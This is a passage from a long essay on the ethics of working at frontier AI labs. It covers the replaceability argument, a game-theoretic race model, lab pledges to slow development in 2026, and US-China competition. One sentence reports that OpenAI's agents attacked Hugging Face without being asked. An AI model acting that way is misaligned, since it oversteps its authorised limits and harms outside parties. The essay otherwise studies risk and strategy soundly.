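Coxon's case also shows how an interview can make a career look more deliberate than it was. In *The Singularity Paradox*, Alberto places him among the people who would rather do anything other than build superhuman AI but believe it will kill everyone without them, as opposed to those who are eager to build it and believe it will save everyone because of them. But Coxon said that the job at first felt much like any other mathematical research, and that he thought he could leave the philosophy and strategy to other people. He doesn't seem to have taken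 the job to save the world. If many capabilities researchers start out this way, the reasons they give years later may have played little part in their original decision.

### Whose answers are missing

Safety researchers may be the only group whose standard reason for staying is to reduce the risk from inside. That reason looks standard across the field because safety researchers dominate the videos, but they are a minority of the people who make frontier AI, and they have the easiest answer to give. Coxon is the only capabilities researcher whose reasons we know in any detail, and he no longer accepts them.

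Current employees also have to consider their employers, and a researcher who stays mainly for the money has little reason to say so on camera. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement called Pacing the Frontier. In a copy of the signatory list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 267 of the 1,134 signatories (nearly a quarter) are anonymous, even though the other 867 gave their names. Some may simply value their privacy, but people that careful about a signature are unlikely to volunteer for a video. Only 70 signatories, about one in sixteen, left a public comment, so we can learn little from the list about why the rest signed or why they still work where they do.

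People who leave can speak more freely, though not always. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company said he could keep his vested equity only if he promised not to disparage it. He refused to sign and eventually kept the equity. Former employees who did sign had a reason to keep quiet, at least while the agreement bound them. Coxon's finances make him more credible than most. He told Mills that he left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, which takes six months, and that he still has equity in OpenAI. He would therefore lose money if his warnings lowered OpenAI's value.

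Even so, we hear from only some of the people who leave. Alberto thinks many others like Coxon have left the industry unnoticed. Coxon made his decision alone, according to Hindustan Times, but then consulted friends and members of the AI safety community, who helped him reach a large audience by quickly amplifying what he said. Someone who left with a different complaint, or with no contacts in that community, would have been much easier to miss.

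People who leave are also describing arguments they have rejected. Coxon called accepting the race "a hubristic gamble" in the thread that Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) quotes, and few people at Anthropic would say that their strategy requires evil competitors. Accounts from people who left are most reliable where people who stayed confirm them. There is good evidence that lab staff really believe their rivals are less responsible, because Marks, who still works at Anthropic, confirms that they do. The evidence for the plan to gather power first is weaker, because it comes mainly from Kokotajlo's memory of conversations.

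The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of testimony from researchers at Chinese labs. Palisade and New York Magazine interviewed people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the Axios report covered only OpenAI and Anthropic. We can't tell from these sources whether researchers at Chinese labs also fear extinction, or whether they keep going because they think the Americans won't stop.

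## If someone else would take the job, does it matter who does it?

Neel Nanda and, by Jasmine Sun's account, many other lab staff think that the labs would carry on without them. As a defence of working at a frontier lab, the argument has four steps:

1. The lab will do this work whether or not I take part.
2. My refusal would therefore change little or nothing.
3. Only the difference I make counts for or against taking the job.
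4. So refusing achieves nothing, and I may as well take the job.

People use this argument well outside AI. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair saying in 2002 that if Britain stopped supplying arms, someone else would. A contract killer could make the same argument, and hardly anyone would accept it. So at least one step in the argument must sometimes fail, but it is hard to say which.

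### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the standard example in *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and the family is under strain because his wife has to support them. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man replies that refusing won't close the laboratory, and that the job would go to someone without George's scruples, who would probably push the research along faster.

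A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their overall consequences, would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this overlooked the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what other people do.

Jonathan Glover discussed a similar chemist in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). He defended judging acts by their consequences, but thought the chemist had probably overlooked some. Someone who turns down the weapons job can look for more useful research, which the other candidates might not bother to do. Refusing on principle also makes weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and leaves the refuser free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover conceded that these side effects won't always justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might still do best to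 take the job.

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) applied the same reasoning to careers in general. In its example, Sophie could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone who saved nine, so her taking it saves one extra life a week. By the same reasoning, MacAskill argued, an oil engineer makes nobody worse off if she causes no more emissions than her replacement would have. He didn't extend this defence to "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing.

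The proviso is awkward for capabilities researchers. A lab tries to hire the best candidate, and if it hires well, that person will advance AI faster than the runner-up would have. George was different, because he would have held the research back. So was Oskar Schindler, one of MacAskill's real examples. He ran munitions factories for the Nazis to earn the money to save 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran them badly. A researcher who works hard and wins promotion can't claim to be doing what Schindler did. Glover considered a chemist who works just fast enough to keep his job, but thought that anyone who lies constantly at work will find it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

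### How much one worker adds

A worker's counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happens if they take the job and what would happen if they refused it. Suppose a lab would fill the post with probability *p*, and the replacement would be *q* times as productive. The worker then adds a fraction 1 − *p* × *q* of the job's output. If the lab has an 80% chance of finding someone 90% as productive, the worker adds 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28% of the output.

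The answer depends heavily on how rare the worker's skills are, as these invented figures show:

| Worker | Chance that the lab fills the post | Replacement's productivity | Worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 80% | 90% | 28% |
| Junior engineer with many able competitors | 98% | 97% | 5% |
| Senior researcher with rare skills | 50% | 50% | 75% |

The last column gives a share of each job's output, and some jobs produce much more than others. If the senior researcher's job produces ten times as much as the junior engineer's, the senior researcher adds about 150 times as much. So "someone else would do it" is a much better argument for junior staff than for senior staff. If Marks is right that concern about extinction rises with seniority, the argument is weakest for the staff who worry most.

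The formula also leaves out what happens to the candidate who doesn't get the job. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticised such simple calculations because each replacement leaves another post, which someone else then fills, and so on. In the first example, if the unsuccessful candidate gives up on frontier AI, the worker who got the job still adds 28%. If she instead fills a post at a rival lab that would otherwise have stayed empty, and is as productive there as she would have been in the first job, the industry has both of them and the worker adds 100%. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the worker adds 64% on average. People who fear extinction should care about the figure for the whole industry, since a rival lab's superintelligence could kill everyone too.

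The chain can also make refusing look worse. Turning down a capabilities job might pull the next candidate away from useful safety research. Someone who refuses a job at one lab only to take the same job at another has also achieved very little.

### Are lab researchers really replaceable?

Labs bid against one another for well-known researchers, which suggests that the next candidate would be worse, but not necessarily much worse. If a company is about to spend $1 billion on training a model, someone who makes the training 2% more efficient saves it $20 million. The company could sensibly pay millions of dollars for a researcher whose replacement would be 98% as good.

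The more important effect of competition for scarce researchers is that a lab that loses one often hires a replacement from a rival, which then has a gap of its own. Each lab can therefore replace any member of its staff, even though the industry as a whole cannot.

80,000 Hours helped to popularise the idea of replaceability, but later warned people against relying on it in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). The article points out that people who are a good fit for a job probably aren't especially replaceable in it, and recommends asking a potential employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you. A lab researcher could easily ask a manager the same question, and the answer would be better evidence than a general feeling that plenty of other people want the job.

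This question also applies to staff who don't train models. Koehler (2023), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, judged that the vast majority of roles at these companies probably speed up AI progress, including roles outside research and engineering. Many people in those other roles will be easier to replace than a senior researcher, so their individual effect may be small.

### Small effects on a very large outcome

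Glover used a story to argue that small effects still count. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's bowl of beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit believes he has harmed no one, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that when a hundred such acts add up to a noticeable harm, each one counts as a hundredth of the harm, not as zero.

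Thousands of people each add a little to the pace of AI progress, as in Glover's example of the beans. Extinction is more like an election, because it either happens or it doesn't, and one person's work will almost certainly not decide which. Glover accepted that a vote makes no direct difference if the voter knows it can't change the result. But nobody knows how much AI progress would be too much, so each person's work has some small chance of deciding the outcome.

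Even a tiny chance of extinction matters because so many people would die. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that 10,000 people are equally responsible for that risk. Each person's share is then one in 100,000. A junior engineer who adds only 5% of what the job produces is responsible for a one in two million chance of killing more than eight billion people, or about 4,000 deaths on average.

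The inputs are invented, and I wouldn't rely on the figure of 4,000. The calculation assumes that the risk would fall in proportion if fewer people worked on AI, but speeding up progress by an hour may have no effect on whether it ends in disaster, and a good safety researcher may reduce the risk. Still, someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate can't dismiss their own effect merely because it is small. They would have to argue that it is many thousands of times smaller than the calculated figure, or that their work does enough good to make up for the harm.

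### If everyone reasons the same way

Suppose a hundred people are qualified for a job that they would all prefer nobody took. Each would accept an offer, reasoning that one of the other 99 would accept it otherwise. They are right about one another, so the lab fills the job, but it would have stayed empty if they had all refused. The lab can do without any one of them only because the others find the same argument convincing.

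Glover thought the question "What if everyone did that?" was little help in deciding whether to take such a job. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argued that we have to describe the act fully. The chemist is taking a weapons job that someone equally qualified would otherwise take, and if everyone in that position did the same, there would be no more weapons research than before. Ignoring what other people will actually do can also be disastrous, as when a country disarms alone because it would be good if every country disarmed.

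The reply that someone else would take the job is a good one if the other candidates have already made up their minds. But AI researchers read the same arguments and watch what their colleagues do. A researcher whose reasoning is typical can treat her decision as evidence of what many others will decide, which makes it more like choosing a policy for the whole group. Philosophers disagree about whether she should give any weight to similar choices that she doesn't cause.

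She can avoid that dispute if her choice influences other people. Glover used "spirals" for cases where the number of people doing something affects how many others join in. For example, a small political party that gains votes looks more electable and so attracts more. Similarly, each researcher who refuses may make it easier for the next one to refuse. Glover wrote that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". He admitted that it is very hard to tell in advance when a spiral will start.

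In Smart and Williams, Williams thought that George's choice would set no precedent because George wasn't a public enough figure, which is a reason to doubt that one refusal would have much influence. Coxon was hardly a public figure either, but his resignation reached a huge audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* reports that he urged other researchers to consider taking "this moment to call for different conditions". His resignation thread probably mattered more than any effect his departure had on Anthropic's research. Most people who resign can't count on that much attention.

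Researchers can also act together, and a lab can't replace all of them at once even if it can replace them one at a time. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within days. The staff were defending their chief executive and had an offer of jobs at Microsoft, so we can't infer that they would take the same risk to slow AI down.

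### Integrity and complicity

Williams rejected the assumption, shared by the objections so far, that only the difference a person makes counts. George is deeply opposed to chemical weapons, and making them for a living would go against a commitment at the centre of his life. Williams thought this gave George a strong reason to refuse, even if the laboratory would produce more weapons without him.

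Glover discussed a similar idea as the "Solzhenitsyn principle", after the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who had said that lies might come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover objected that people who follow this principle avoid doing wrong themselves while others suffer for it. George's refusal does have a harmful result, because a more zealous chemist gets the job.

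But a lab researcher who says that his replacement would be just as good can't use Glover's objection. If his leaving would change nothing, it would do no harm, so even a slight concern for integrity would favour leaving unless he had some other reason to stay. Even if leaving is pointless because someone else would do the job, that isn't a reason to stay. Nanda stays because he thinks his work reduces the risk, not because someone else would take his place.

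MacAskill replied to Williams with the example of Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to support Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thought Engels showed more integrity by taking the job than he would have by refusing it. The comparison may fit someone who works at a lab to make AI safer, or who gives most of their salary to people trying to slow it down, but it doesn't fit a researcher whose only contribution is to make the models more powerful.

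Complicity is another objection that doesn't depend on making a difference. A getaway driver is complicit in a robbery even if the gang had three other drivers ready. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has proposed an especially demanding view of shared responsibility, in which everyone who helped to cause a bad outcome is by default fully responsible for it, whatever they intended. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies this view to people who develop AI hacking tools, and adds that people are normally to blame only if they could have foreseen the outcome and prevented it. Researchers who publicly warn of extinction have clearly foreseen it. Few of them could prevent it alone, which makes them less to blame, but they could still stop taking part.

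None of this proves that lab staff are doing wrong. The getaway driver is complicit because robbery is wrong, and many researchers think building frontier AI is justified, for instance because a careful company makes the race safer. They aren't complicit in a wrong if they are right about that, but if they are mistaken, the fact that the lab could have hired someone else is not much of an excuse.

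### Is superintelligence inevitable?

A lab's ability to replace one researcher doesn't mean that nobody can stop the work, though people often infer the second from the first. An army can replace almost any soldier, but governments still end wars. To show that superintelligence is inevitable, someone would have to show that governments, companies and researchers couldn't stop it even if they acted together.

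People have held back other technologies. Scientists announced the first sheep cloned from an adult cell in 1997, and many countries banned the cloning of human babies. Nearly thirty years later, there is still no confirmed birth of a cloned human. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and no industry grew up around the technique. One person breaking the norm didn't make it pointless for everyone else to keep it.

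Biological weapons are a less comforting example. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and an international treaty banned the weapons a few years later. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran an enormous programme. The ban probably still did some good, but it didn't stop a determined government that thought it could avoid being caught.

Superintelligence would be harder to stop than human cloning, because companies and governments expect to gain far more from it. But the most capable models currently need huge data centres, which are harder to hide than a biology laboratory. These precedents make it hard to believe that a technology must arrive simply because it is possible, though they don't show whether an agreement to stop would hold.

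People who call superintelligence inevitable also rarely say when it must arrive. Even if someone will eventually build it whatever anyone does, that wouldn't make it inevitable in the next five years. An extra ten years could matter a great deal to anyone who shares Hubinger's view that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

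## Does a careful company make the race safer by joining it?

If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and others would go on building more powerful AI. Companies and their employees both use this fact to defend their work, but the companies usually add that they will build AI more safely than their rivals would, or get those rivals to be safer. The race argument is that building dangerous AI is justified because less careful actors would otherwise build it first.

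### The argument in the companies' own words

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, restates the company's founding case. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers build AI, so it isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Anthropic would develop safety techniques that other companies could adopt, attract good staff by behaving responsibly, and push for regulation. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices won them over. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

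Amodei denies that the race to the top means building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Coxon and Wu described the thinking inside Anthropic in roughly those terms, so either they misunderstood that thinking or the staff rely on a cruder argument than their chief executive does. Amodei comes close to the cruder argument at times. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that not building AI might leave it to authoritarian powers.

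Amodei acknowledges that being ahead gives a company more influence over its rivals but "also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by being ahead Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks the first race doesn't justify the second if even the best safety practices are far from adequate. He also points out that a company in second place can still set an example, which Amodei accepts.

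OpenAI made a similar case in its 2018 charter, writing that advocating for safety would not be enough and that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence the outcome. It also promised to stop competing and start helping if another careful project came close to building AGI first. Google DeepMind's founders started their company in 2010, before there was much of a race to join. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has recently argued for rules that would cover everyone. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, reports that Hassabis proposed a standards body to test frontier models across the industry.

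The history of these companies is awkward for the race argument. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They helped found OpenAI that year. Amodei and several colleagues came to distrust OpenAI's direction and left to found Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. Each group may have been right about the company it distrusted, but that company kept developing AI, so the race gained another competitor each time.

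### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes how an extra competitor affects the danger. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk then depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.7, there is a 70% chance that the winner's AI works well and a 30% chance of disaster for everyone.

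The teams choose their safety levels without knowing anyone's capability, including their own. Three numbers then determine what they do:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *μ* (mu) is how much capability varies. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*, so if *μ* is large, skipping precautions gives a team only a small advantage.
- *e* is the enmity between teams. At 0, a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

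Suppose *n* teams all have safety *s*, and one of them cuts its own by a small amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But there is a 1/*n* chance that it would have won anyway, in which case the cut only makes its AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*), or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1.

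When *μ* = 1 and the hostility between teams, *e*, is also 1, two teams each choose a safety of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With three teams, each chooses 1/3 and the chance rises to 67%. If *e* is only 0.5, two teams take full precautions and there is no danger, but a third team raises the chance of disaster to 33%. Reducing the hostility between competitors can therefore matter more than reducing their number.

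An extra team can sometimes make the race safer. When each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If capability matters a lot (*μ* = 4, with *e* = 0.5), a third team lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 3.1%.

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same preferences, so we have to extend their model to include a careful company. Suppose that one team keeps its safety at a fixed level whatever happens, and that the ordinary teams know this and adjust. With *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 and nobody knowing their capability, the results are as follows:

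| Teams in the race | Safety of the ordinary teams | Chance that the careful team wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary | 50% | – | 50% |
| Three ordinary | 33% | – | 67% |
| Two ordinary, one fixed at 70% safety | 43% | 13% | 53% |
| Two ordinary, one fixed at 100% safety | 48% | 4% | Just under 50% |
| Two ordinary, one fixed at 100% safety with a large lead | 27% | 60% | 29% |
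| One ordinary, one fixed at 100% safety | 82% | 33% | 12% |

In the third row, the new team is much more careful than the original two were, but it still raises the danger. It rarely wins, and the others take fewer precautions because they have another rival to beat. Even a perfectly careful newcomer does almost no good unless it is also far ahead. The large lead in the table is one unit of capability, as much as a rival could gain by abandoning every precaution. The careful team does far more good in the last row, where it replaces an ordinary team.

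Anthropic's founders mostly added another company to the race. They took talented people away from OpenAI, which may have slowed it for a while, but they didn't replace it.

These figures aren't estimates of the real danger. In the example, the ordinary teams consider a careful rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is extreme. More importantly, the careful team can only help by winning, whereas Amodei mainly argues that a careful company changes how the others behave. If Anthropic publishes a technique that makes every company's AI safer with little effort, it could reduce the danger without winning. The model is a good reason to doubt that being more careful than one's rivals is enough, but it doesn't measure how much Anthropic has influenced its rivals.

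### The only justification left

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, for a job at Anthropic. His essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He doesn't think the technology's medical and economic benefits currently justify any company, including his new employer, in developing superintelligence. He thinks the only viable justifications rest on the possibility that someone else will develop it anyway.

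Carlsmith thinks some appeals of this kind are bad, such as the argument that other people will build it anyway "and I want to be part of the action". A company that justifies building AI on the grounds that others will do so anyway loses that justification once its rivals are willing and able to stop, so it ought to want an agreement that would stop everyone. Carlsmith accepts this and says that Anthropic should be ready to support such an agreement.

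Critics call the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. Some philosophers conclude that each participant should follow the policy it would like all of them to follow, in this case refusing to race. Carlsmith replies that some companies and potential entrants apparently intend to race whatever anyone else does. Their decisions don't depend on Anthropic's decisions or resemble them, so if Anthropic refused to race, it would not be refusing along with everyone else.

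I think this reply is a good answer to the demand that Anthropic shut down on principle. It supports a company that wants to keep moving at full speed less well, because the need for speed depends on how far behind the reckless companies are. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress and the rest will find it hard to catch up. If he is right, the leaders could slow down a good deal before a more reckless company overtook them.

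If nobody can align a superintelligence, a careful company also gains nothing by building one before a careless company does. Carlsmith believes that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and Hubinger has said something close to this about Anthropic.

The race argument can fail even if careful companies are somewhat safer. Suppose a rival's superintelligence would have a 50% chance of killing everyone and a careful company's would have a 40% chance. If the careful company has a 30% chance of winning, joining the race lowers the overall risk by three percentage points. But if its arrival makes everyone hurry, adding five points to both figures, the overall risk rises from 50% to 52%. Defenders of the race argument need some reason to think the first effect is larger than the second.

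### Could a company stop alone?

Irving thinks the companies could stop without waiting for an agreement. Anthropic has since shown that a company can at least slow down alone. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later, Amodei announced it was delaying pretraining of its next flagship model from November until at least January. Stopping for good would cost far more than a six-week delay, and investors might try to prevent it. Still, when executives say "we can't stop", we should ask whether they mean that stopping is impossible or only that it would be expensive and might not help.

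Stopping might not help much if rivals hired the company's staff and took over its customers. But Amodei can't consistently say that stopping would have no effect, because he admits that being ahead accelerates the field. If a leading company speeds everyone up, its departure should slow everyone down, at least for a while. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out and turn to advocacy, or to alignment research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that it would.

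### Would they slow down if the others did?

A company that won't slow down alone might do so if its rivals did too. In July 2026, lab employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, asking the US government to support an international effort. Their central request was for the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026).

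The signatories asked for the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. CNN overstated this when it reported that they had urged the government to slow it. In its statement of support, OpenAI likewise said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*). So the letter is good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down together, but weaker evidence that they would have used it that summer.

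Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face without being asked to. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment.

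He proposed three steps. Each company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

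*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said that OpenAI would also let evaluators in. Hassabis expressed support. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but then said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model from customers would do little about Amodei's first worry, because a company could still use the model to build the next one.

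If the executives meant what they said, their situation is closer to an assurance problem than to a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance problem, each side would rather slow down if the other does, but would rather race than be the only one to slow down. The scores below are invented, and show how good each outcome is for one of two labs:

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance problem |
|---|---|---|
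| Both labs slow down | 3 | 4 |
| Only the rival slows down | 4 | 3 |
| Both labs race | 2 | 2 |
| Only this lab slows down | 0 | 0 |

A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would most like to race ahead while its rival slows down. A lab that takes extinction seriously may prefer that both slow down, because being first is worth little if hurrying kills everyone. That would swap its top two outcomes and leave the rest of its ranking unchanged. Two such labs could keep an agreement to slow down without being forced to, as long as each was convinced that the other was keeping it.

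With the scores in the table, slowing down is the better choice only if the lab is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will slow down too. Now suppose that there are five labs, that slowing down works only if all five do it, and that each has a 90% chance of keeping its word. The chance that the other four all do so is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66%, just under the two-thirds needed. So five labs could all want to slow down and still keep racing because none of them trusted the rest quite enough.

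This is why the evaluators matter. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that voluntary cooperation will go better if permanent evaluators make it possible to verify what companies do. Public statements of support aren't much use for verification, because in both columns of the table a lab that intends to race is better off if its rival slows down, and so has every reason to say that it favours slowing down. Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for a slower one. Amodei may be sincere, but a slowdown that preserved everyone's position would suit Anthropic better than it would suit companies trying to catch up.

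A single company can also spoil the agreement if it prefers to race whatever the others do, which is the difficulty Carlsmith raised. By November Amodei was arguing for legislation on similar grounds. He called self-regulation insufficient because one company that didn't comply could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa*. A law could punish that company, so that it no longer gained by racing. In September, President Trump had already rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

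### What came of the pledges by December 2026

The companies made the most progress on independent evaluation. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architectures. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly dispute them.

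That is much more than outsiders had before, but Reuters had also learned that Anthropic and OpenAI first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. By December, thezvi judged that neither company was providing the full employee-like access it had promised, partly because both wanted to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator with limited access can still catch some broken promises, but rivals can be less confident that it has caught them all.

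Companies had done less to slow the pace itself. Anthropic's delay is the best evidence that any of them was serious about slowing down, because the company loses time at the frontier. Amodei said the delay would last longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its security by January. But UA.News notes that smaller-scale research continued during the delay and would make up some of the lost time. Diario TI also reports that Amodei described Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

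According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), OpenAI echoed the CEO's call for guardrails. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Such limits might matter a great deal later, but they wouldn't reassure a rival deciding whether to train its next model in January.

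Amodei also proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* reports that some safety experts thought his proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence outright.

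Amodei wrote in his November essay that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", citing authoritarian states, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely. thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would, the obstacle is a lack of trust, which evaluators and treaties could help to overcome. If he wouldn't, then Anthropic has reasons for building superintelligence other than that others would build it anyway, and Carlsmith's justification doesn't cover what the company is doing.

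## Must democracies build it before China does?

American law could make OpenAI and Anthropic slow down together, but it couldn't bind DeepSeek or Moonshot, two leading Chinese AI companies. So people who want American companies to stop racing one another may still think that the United States has to race China. Their argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will give decisive power to whichever country has it first.
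2. If the United States slows down, China will build it.
3. Chinese control of that power would be worse than American control.
4. A large American lead makes the outcome safer.

### Who makes the argument

The best-known early version of this argument is *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. *Summary of Situational Awareness* says he expected AGI by about 2027 and vastly superhuman systems about a year later. Under the heading "The Free World Must Prevail", he wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" (reproduced in BMann Consulting's *Situational Awareness*). Some people in Washington already thought this way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because of a belief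 that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

Amodei made the case in January 2025. He and Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, wrote in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025) that AI would probably become "the most powerful and strategic technology in history". Later that month, Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* described two possible worlds. If China could get millions of advanced chips, both countries would have extremely powerful AI, and China might pull ahead by devoting more of its talent to military uses. If export controls kept the chips from China, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, they might turn that lead into "a durable advantage". The essay did not discuss the danger of losing control of AI.

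A year later he wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In November 2026 President Trump repeated his shorter version of the argument, "Whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026).

### Would a lead be decisive?

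A lead in AI can be worth having. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper about competition with China, gives the example of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese lab had built it first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had a comparable tool.

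But a head start of a few months isn't permanent dominance. Anthropic warns in the paper that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line where one side wins for good. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a slight advantage in models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering.

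The usual answer is that recursive self-improvement could let the leader pull further and further ahead. But it is also the most likely way for people to lose control of AI, so hurrying to gain a lead is more dangerous the more decisive that lead would be. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that, left unchecked, recursive self-improvement could outrun our ability to understand and control AI systems.

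### Would China carry on alone?

Chinese companies are close enough to take advantage of a long American pause. In January 2025 Amodei judged that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of US models seven to ten months older. In May 2026 Anthropic put the best American systems "at least several months ahead" of the best Chinese ones, though it called such estimates uncertain. *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, a September 2026 Bloomberg report on NDTV, said that China had kept narrowing the gap despite US restrictions.

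Anthropic's explanation for the small gap weakens the second premise. Anthropic says Chinese labs keep up partly by using smuggled or rented American chips, and partly by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If so, an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese labs would have less to copy. China would probably continue, but it might do so much more slowly. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and stops completely. China would catch up in six months at its present pace, but would take a year at half that pace.

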